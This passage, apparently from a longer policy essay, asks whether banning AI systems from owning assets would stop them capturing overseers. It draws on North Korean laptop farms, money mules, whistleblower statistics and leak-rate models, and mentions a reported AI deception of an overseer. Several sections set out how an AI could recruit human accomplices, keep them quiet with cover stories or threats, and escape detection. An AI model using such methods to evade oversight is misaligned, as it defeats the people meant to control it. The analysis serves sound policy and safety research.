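The third link matters most to the dispute about ownership. Lemoine's story shows that an AI can convince an overseer, and the AISI incident shows that an AI may try to deceive one. But neither system was selected for recruiting patrons. Google built LaMDA to hold conversations, and Mythos 5 was trying to finish a difficult task. If capable models do these things without that selection, a ban on AI property does not create the danger.

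A ban on AI owning assets could still make officials more exposed to persuasion if it left more agents dependent on donations and those agents treated officials as they treat donors. Agents seem likely to do this to some extent, but how much is unknown. An institution with independent reviewers could withstand a good deal of this persuasion.

### Capture with money

Wealth can also capture institutions without changing anyone's mind. A company can fund a politician's campaign or hire lobbyists who used to work for the regulator. An official who hopes for a job in the industry may go easy on it for years without receiving a payment that a prosecutor could point to. An AI with enough money could do all of this through human employees.

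Money can also buy persuasion. *Polarization by Design* (2025) sets out a theoretical model in which an elite needs majority support for its policies and can pay to shift public opinion. As AI makes persuasion cheaper, the elite is less constrained by public opinion and more able to choose it. The model doesn't estimate how large this effect is in practice. The heater campaign was similar in that Klink hired a company that guaranteed a certain number of messages. An agent with a large enough budget could hire such a company without needing to be persuasive itself.

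An AI that owns assets can therefore capture an overseer or official by every method available to an AI without assets, and by several others. Ownership makes capture easier for any individual AI, so opponents of a ban on AIs owning assets have to argue from how the ban would affect which AIs are selected.

They have a better argument about detection. Lobbying leaves records, and reporters used California's filings to establish that Klink's firm worked for the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the heater rules. But Klink did not answer questions about who had paid for the campaign. Someone who helps an AI out of conviction might not appear in any such filing or break any bribery law.

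People who have been persuaded of something tend to reveal it. Lemoine told his managers, 200 colleagues and a newspaper what he believed about LaMDA and why, which gave all of them a chance to disagree. An official who had taken money from an AI would have had good reason to keep quiet.

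## Human accomplices as the weak point: laptop farms, money mules and whistleblowers

Blake Lemoine told everyone he could about LaMDA because he thought he was doing the right thing, but an accomplice to a crime has good reason to keep quiet. North Korea has depended on accomplices for years, and its situation is close to the one an AI would face under an ownership ban. UN sanctions oblige other countries to send home North Koreans who earn money there, and a company that pays one may be breaking the law. A North Korean programmer who wants an American salary therefore needs somebody in the United States to collect it.

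### Christina Chapman's laptop farm

North Korea has sent thousands of programmers around the world to get remote jobs under false, stolen or borrowed American identities. The usual arrangement has five steps:

1. The programmer applies for a job under an American's name.
2. The employer posts a work laptop to a US address, where a helper lives.
3. The helper plugs it in and installs software that lets the programmer control it from abroad, so the employer sees an American internet connection.
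4. The employer pays the wages into an account that the helper controls.
5. The helper keeps a fee and sends the rest overseas.

Investigators call a house full of such computers a laptop farm. Christina Chapman ran one in Arizona. According to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025), she helped North Koreans get jobs at 309 American companies, including a television network, a carmaker and an aerospace manufacturer. The scheme used 68 stolen identities and brought in more than $17 million. Agents who searched her home in October 2023 seized over 90 laptops, and she had kept notes matching each one to a company and an identity. She had sent another 49 devices overseas, some of them to a Chinese city on the North Korean border. She pleaded guilty, and in July 2025 a judge sentenced her to 102 months in prison.

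Chapman charged the North Koreans $176,850, according to Fortune (2025), or about 1% of the $17 million. Wages passed through her accounts, so the programmers could pay her out of what they earned and needed no money upfront. An AI agent that owned nothing could make the same offer. Chapman could also have kept more than her fee. The judge ordered her to forfeit about $284,556 that was due to go to North Korea, and if she had spent it, no US court would have helped the programmers recover it.

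An FBI official said after Chapman's sentencing that North Korea "can't succeed without the assistance of willing U.S. citizens". Supporters of an ownership ban have this dependence in mind, because police can search a human accomplice and a court can imprison them. But that requires somebody to suspect the accomplice first, and the employers knew Chapman only as a delivery address.

### What the prosecutions changed

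Kejia Wang of New Jersey managed at least five other hosts, who together kept hundreds of company computers at their homes. He and one of the hosts, Zhenxing Wang, set up shell companies whose bank accounts received millions of dollars from employers. According to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*, the scheme earned North Korea more than $5 million and the six American helpers nearly $700,000. In April 2026, Kejia Wang was sentenced to 108 months and Zhenxing Wang to 92 months. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, ran a website that sold and rented identities to overseas programmers. He managed as many as 871 identities and paid people in three states to host computers. He was sentenced to 60 months, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*.

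In October 2026 prosecutors announced charges against 14 more people and searches of over 40 homes in Texas. *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme* (Otto, 2026) reports that agents seized about 187 devices. That is an average of fewer than five per home. The news site The Record gives figures for two earlier rounds of searches, and together the figures show a clear trend.

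| Searches | Sites | Devices seized | Devices per site |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2023, Chapman's home | 1 | Over 90 | Over 90 |
| October 2024, three states | 8 | Over 70 | About 9 |
| June 2025, 14 states | 21 | About 137 | 6 or 7 |
| September 2026, Texas | Over 40 | About 187 | Fewer than 5 |

Some of these counts include remote-access hardware as well as laptops, and the FBI chose where to search, so the ratios are rough. But the FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026) describes the same change as deliberate. The programmers now use more laptop farms with fewer laptops at each, so that one raid does less damage. At the Texas ratio, hosting Chapman's 90 laptops would take about 20 homes.

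The prosecutions therefore seem to have spread the scheme out, with little sign that they shrank it. In August, the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) cited an estimate that the scheme earns North Korea $800 million a year. Fortune reported a much lower FBI estimate of between hundreds of millions and $1 billion over five years, so nobody seems to know the total well. CrowdStrike, a security company that assisted law enforcement, expected the Texas operation to have only a "limited impact", mostly in the area of the raids.

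The scheme has become more expensive to run because the programmers now pay Americans to take drug tests, give fingerprints and sit through job interviews for them. Some programmers also hire freelancers in Pakistan, India or Nigeria to do the job for a fraction of the salary.

Opponents of an ownership ban expect it to push AI towards recruiting humans, and they could cite a rough parallel in North Korea's programmers, some of whom seem to have become recruiters because of sanctions and better detection. According to the FBI, some have discussed the best places online to find Americans in financial trouble, and have looked for people who will do as they are asked without question if paid. They invent companies and produce official-looking documents, and often claim that the programmer is an Eastern European displaced by the war in Ukraine. A researcher who writes as Heiner for the Security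 Alliance, a group that studies online crime, describes a shift from applying for jobs to recruiting collaborators, some of whom don't know whom they are helping.

Recruiting hosts has not obviously made the North Koreans good at winning over people in authority. Their attempts to get jobs at two US government agencies were "generally unsuccessful", according to the IRS. A court has convicted at least one active-duty soldier of lending his identity (Greig, 2026, *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms*), but a soldier who rents out his name is still a paid helper. Winning over a bank's compliance officer or an FBI investigator would be closer to capturing an AI's overseer. None of these accounts describes that, though it is also the kind of success that would be hardest to discover.

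### Money mules

Thieves who steal bank passwords need accomplices too, and a shortage of accomplices may limit them more than any security software does. *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) starts from a US rule that caps a consumer's loss from an unauthorised electronic transfer at $50 and makes the bank refund the rest. If a password were enough to send money irreversibly and without trace, any customer could rob the bank by moving their own savings to a secret account and reporting a theft. Florêncio and Herley infer that banks must be able to reverse any transfer that needs only a password.

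That makes a stolen password nearly worthless by itself. The thief needs a money mule, a person who receives stolen money and passes it on. In Florêncio and Herley's example, a thief sends $9,000 from a victim's account to a mule who thinks they have a job handling payments for a foreign firm. The mule keeps $900 as commission and sends $8,100 to the thief through a service such as Western Union, signing for the transfer in person. When the victim complains, the bank refunds them and takes the $9,000 back from the mule.

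| | Before the victim complains | Afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Victim | −$9,000 | $0 |
| Mule | +$900 | −$8,100 |
| Thief | +$8,100 | +$8,100 |

The thief has really stolen from the mule, because the bank can reverse the payment the mule received but not the one the mule sent. If the mule's account is empty, a bank bears the loss.

Stolen passwords are far more plentiful than the mules needed to use them. The journalist Brian Krebs, who claimed to have interviewed more than 150 mules, says most are good for a single transfer. Researchers watching a network of hijacked computers called Torpig saw it collect 8,310 banking passwords in ten days, a rate of about 303,000 a year, and using them all would have taken about as many mules. The low asking prices for stolen accounts also suggest that mules are scarcer. Sellers asked for at most about 5% of an account's balance, leaving the rest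 for whoever could get the money out. Florêncio and Herley warn that nobody had observed an actual sale at these prices, but a seller who could easily empty a $5,000 account would hardly offer it for a few dollars.

Their argument covers American consumer accounts in 2011, before cryptocurrency gave thieves another way to make irreversible payments. But money in a bank still has to leave the bank before it can be turned into cryptocurrency, and mules are still in use. The FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), which several governments contributed to, describes programmers who have their wages paid into someone else's bank account and let that person keep a share.

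It is unclear how many mules know what they are doing. Florêncio and Herley treat them as dupes, while the FBI says that North Korea's American helpers include both "witting and unwitting" people. In a 2023 operation coordinated by Europol, police identified 10,759 mules and arrested 1,013 people, but neither number shows how many knew what they were involved in. Anyone the police catch also has a reason to claim ignorance.

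Persuasive AI could make mules much less scarce. If recruiting one takes two hours of messages, recruiting 303,000 a year would keep about 300 people busy full time, whereas a language model could hold all those conversations cheaply. That would remove the limit if mules are scarce because recruiting them takes so much work. It would help much less if the shortage is of people who have a bank account and will believe the story, or if banks freeze accounts faster. Some suspicious jobs on RentAHuman drew dozens of applicants, which suggests that willing people are not so rare.

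An ownership ban would put an AI agent in much the same position as the password thief. It might earn or steal any amount online and still be unable to spend it on anything that requires a name. Mules show that this can be a serious obstacle. In Florêncio and Herley's account, they limit theft because there are too few of them, even if none of them reports it, whereas supporters of relying on intermediaries usually emphasize the chance that one will tell someone.

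### How often insiders talk

None of the official accounts of the Chapman and Wang cases mentions an accomplice who went to the police, though a press release might well leave out an informant. Wang's group had at least six American helpers and ran for about three years. If each helper had a 10% chance of going to the police in any year, there was about an 85% chance that at least one would do so over the three years, compared with about 17% if the yearly chance was 1%. Three years without an informant would therefore be surprising only at the higher rate.

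Company fraud provides many more cases. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees revealed 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main financial regulator. Journalists, industry regulators, investors and others revealed the rest.

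Those were frauds that came to light. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), by the same three economists, estimates how many stay hidden, using the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002. Andersen's clients all had to find new auditors and came under unusually close scrutiny, so more of their frauds should have surfaced. Comparing them with other companies suggested that only about a third of frauds normally come out. If employees reveal 17% of that third, they expose roughly one fraud in 18.

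The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners gets a somewhat higher figure, with employees exposing about one detected fraud in five. In its 2024 survey of cases its members had investigated, tips exposed 43% of the frauds, and about half the tips came from employees. But many of these cases are thefts from the employer, which colleagues have little to lose by reporting. Neither figure measures how often accomplices report a scheme that is paying them.

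Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate a leak rate per person. Let *N* be the number of people keeping a secret and *p* the chance that any one of them gives it away in a year, deliberately or by accident. Then the chance that the secret is out after *t* years is

*L* = 1 − e^(−*tφ*), where *φ* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Here *φ* is the chance that at least one person leaks in a given year. Grimes took three secrets that had come out, assumed that each had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did, and solved for the lowest *p* consistent with that assumption.

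| Secret | People | Years until exposure | Leaks per million people per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PRISM, a US programme of internet surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| The Tuskegee study, which left Black men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| Misleading forensic evidence from the FBI's laboratory | 500 | 6 | 245 |

At the lowest of these rates, 1,257 people could keep a secret for ten years with a 5% chance of exposure. Grimes concludes that large conspiracies fail, and that the ones that last probably do so by staying small.

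The main objections come from the philosopher Kurtis Hagen and, before him, M Dentith. In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, Hagen (2022) points out that Grimes's sample leaves out every secret that people have kept, which would make *p* too high. Grimes also counted the entire staff of the National Security Agency, which would make *p* too low. If only 300 of those 30,000 people knew about PRISM, the true rate would be about 100 times higher. Grimes concedes both problems and thinks the inflated headcounts matter more. That may be right, but it leaves *p* uncertain by a factor of about 100.

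Dentith's objection is more damaging to the case that intermediaries are a weak point. Grimes's model is about conspirators who leak, but none of the three leakers was a conspirator. Edward Snowden revealed PRISM, Peter Buxtun revealed the Tuskegee study, and Frederic Whitehurst revealed the FBI laboratory's failings. Each had discovered something wrong at the institution where he worked. Employees who report fraud may be in much the same position. When an AI works through a handful of people in separate homes, they have few honest colleagues nearby to notice anything.

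*The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* (Robbins, 2017) also criticizes the calculation, which does have an easily checked fault. Since *φ* is a probability, it can't exceed 1, so the chance of exposure in the first year can't exceed 1 − 1/e, or 63%, even if a billion people know. The answer also changes with the unit of time. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) used a weekly leak rate and found that a secret shared by 886,640 drug-company employees would have a 95% chance of coming out within 45 weeks. The same leak rate in the yearly formula gives about three years. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixed a different error, which affects only groups that change in size. The fault makes little difference for small groups with low leak rates, and for a single year it can be avoided by using *φ* itself as the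 chance of exposure.

### Twenty helpers or two hundred

Suppose an AI works through 20 human intermediaries, each with a 1% chance of disclosing the operation in any given year. The chance that at least one discloses it that year is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%.

| Helpers | Each helper's yearly chance of disclosing | Chance of exposure within a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 1% | 18% |
| 200 | 1% | 87% |
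| 200 | 0.1% | 18% |
| 190 and 10 | 0.1% and 5% | 50% |

With 200 such helpers, exposure is very likely. If the AI persuades them so well that each one's chance of disclosing the operation falls to 0.1%, the risk returns to its original level. The risk depends roughly on the number of helpers multiplied by each one's chance of disclosure. Persuasion therefore reduces an AI's risk of exposure only if it lowers that chance by a larger factor than it raises the number of people involved.

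These percentages are invented, and 1% is about 40 times Grimes's highest estimate. At Grimes's highest estimate, 200 helpers would have less than a 5% chance of exposing anything in a year.

The last row of the table shows why persuading most helpers isn't enough. In that row, 190 helpers are devoted and ten are wavering, and the ten account for nearly three-quarters of the risk. An AI would have to keep every helper loyal, which may take a lot of continuing effort. In the 2026 comparison of AI with expert human persuaders, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues questioned people again, typically ten months later, and found that most of the AI's effect on their opinions had disappeared.

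It isn't clear that devotion makes people quieter, since Lemoine and the GPT-4o campaigners talked constantly. A persona that asked its users for secrecy might get it, since people keep secrets for those they love. Public cases can't show how often this happens, because they exclude anyone who kept the secret.

North Korea appears to lower the chance of disclosure in cheaper ways. It looks for people who won't ask questions and gives some of them a false story, so they have little to disclose. The FBI also reports threats of violence to keep helpers working. According to Greig, the programmers have hired Americans to intimidate laptop hosts at their homes. An AI with money could hire such people too. None of these methods requires a talent for winning people over, so an AI could rely on them without being the persuasive kind that opponents of a ban fear.

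Persuasion might help an AI most by reducing the number of people it needs. Twenty paid hosts can keep 90 laptops running, but one persuaded engineer with access to a model's weights can copy the model. If each helper, paid or persuaded, has a 1% chance per year of disclosing the scheme, replacing twenty helpers with one cuts the yearly risk of disclosure from 18% to 1%.

The example still gives some support to a ban. An agent with its own wallet needs nobody to hold its money, so for that part of its activity it has no human accomplice who could expose it. Even very loyal intermediaries add some risk of exposure. However, the agent's payments may be visible on a public blockchain, unlike a patron's card payments.

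Exposure also has to come in time and lead to action. Hagen cites the philosopher David Coady, who observes that many conspiracies need secrecy only until they have achieved their aim. Even extensive disclosure can have no effect. Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors before the laboratory scandal became public, and researchers had published the Tuskegee study's results in medical journals all along. The US government has been warning companies about North Korean programmers since at least May 2022, and companies are still hiring them. An AI would gain more by winning over the person who receives the complaints than by keeping 200 helpers quiet.

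### When the threat of punishment keeps people quiet

The threat of prison deters people from helping, but it also gives those who have already helped a reason to stay quiet. Someone in Chapman's position who would face 102 months if the police found out, and who thinks the chance of that is 10%, faces an expected sentence of about ten months by staying quiet. Confessing makes sense only if it would bring a shorter sentence than that. Doubling the penalty for everyone would deter more recruits, but it wouldn't encourage confessions, because it would double the expected sentence for both choices.

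Much lighter penalties for helpers who confess would help. Competition authorities have long offered immunity to the first member of a cartel to come forward, which gives every member a reason to hurry. The same offer could work on an AI's helpers, and better on 200 than on 20, because each would have more people who might confess first. The AI could weaken the offer by telling each helper that they are the only one, which helpers who never meet could not easily check.

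Rewards also seem to work. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees revealed 41% of frauds in health care, where whistleblowers can claim a share of the money the government recovers, and 14% in industries without such payments. The State Department is using the same incentive against North Korea, offering up to $5 million for information that disrupts the financing behind the Wang scheme. A reward aimed at AI operations would have to compete with whatever the AI pays its accomplices. Chapman's pay, for comparison, was $176,850. The reward would be less tempting to someone who helps the AI for free because they believe in it.

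Liability discourages disclosure most when it covers people who didn't know what they were doing. Someone who learns halfway through a job that their foreign employer is an AI would make an excellent witness, but has reason to stay silent if the law already treats them as guilty. Ohio's bill has a mild version of this problem, because it requires owners and developers to report serious incidents that they may then have to pay for. A rule could protect anyone who reports promptly after finding out, while punishing those who carry on.

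Deterrence misses some potential accomplices. When the Justice Department announced a set of raids in June 2025, an FBI official warned people not to host laptop farms, and several long prison sentences have followed. Yet agents found dozens of suspected farms in Texas alone the next year. The people North Korea now seeks out are short of money, may believe a cover story, and probably don't read Justice Department announcements.

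### Human cooperation as a restraint on power

Larger plans need more people, and some writers think this need has protected societies from worse harms than wage fraud. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that anyone trying to seize a country has needed many others to cooperate. A general needs soldiers who will obey and officials who will keep the government running, and if enough of them refuse, the attempt fails. AI that can do the work of these soldiers and officials would remove the need for their cooperation.

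Davidson and colleagues focus more on people who use AI to take power than on AI that takes it for itself. A head of government might replace staff with AI systems loyal only to that person. A developer might build a secret loyalty into systems that an army later buys. Or a small group might have sole access to AI far better at strategy and hacking than anyone else's.

AI could make a plot much less likely to be exposed by reducing the number of people who need to know about it. If a plot needs 2,000 people for a year and each has a 0.1% chance of revealing it in that time, the chance of exposure is 86%. If AI does most of the work and only 20 equally loyal people need to know, the chance is 2%.

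The need for human cooperation has been an unreliable restraint, though. Some coups have succeeded with a few army units while everyone else waited to see who would win. Governments can also force people to cooperate. North Korea keeps an estimated 85–90% of what its programmers earn, according to the FBI. *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings* (Greig, 2026) describes a man in Russia whose job, according to the US Treasury, is to monitor a group of these programmers and make sure they meet their earnings targets.

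A ban on AI owning property would do little to preserve the restraint that Davidson and colleagues describe, because a ministry that replaced its soldiers and clerks with machines would own the machines itself and so comply with the ban. To protect against that, a country would need rules about which posts people must hold, or safeguards that Davidson and colleagues recommend, such as training AI to refuse to help with a coup and checking it for hidden loyalties.

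The ban matters more for an AI acting on its own behalf. It would still need people to sign leases, open accounts and receive computers, and those people could refuse. But an AI that does its own planning, programming and correspondence needs far fewer people than a general does. The programmers who relied on Chapman needed only one address for 90 laptops.
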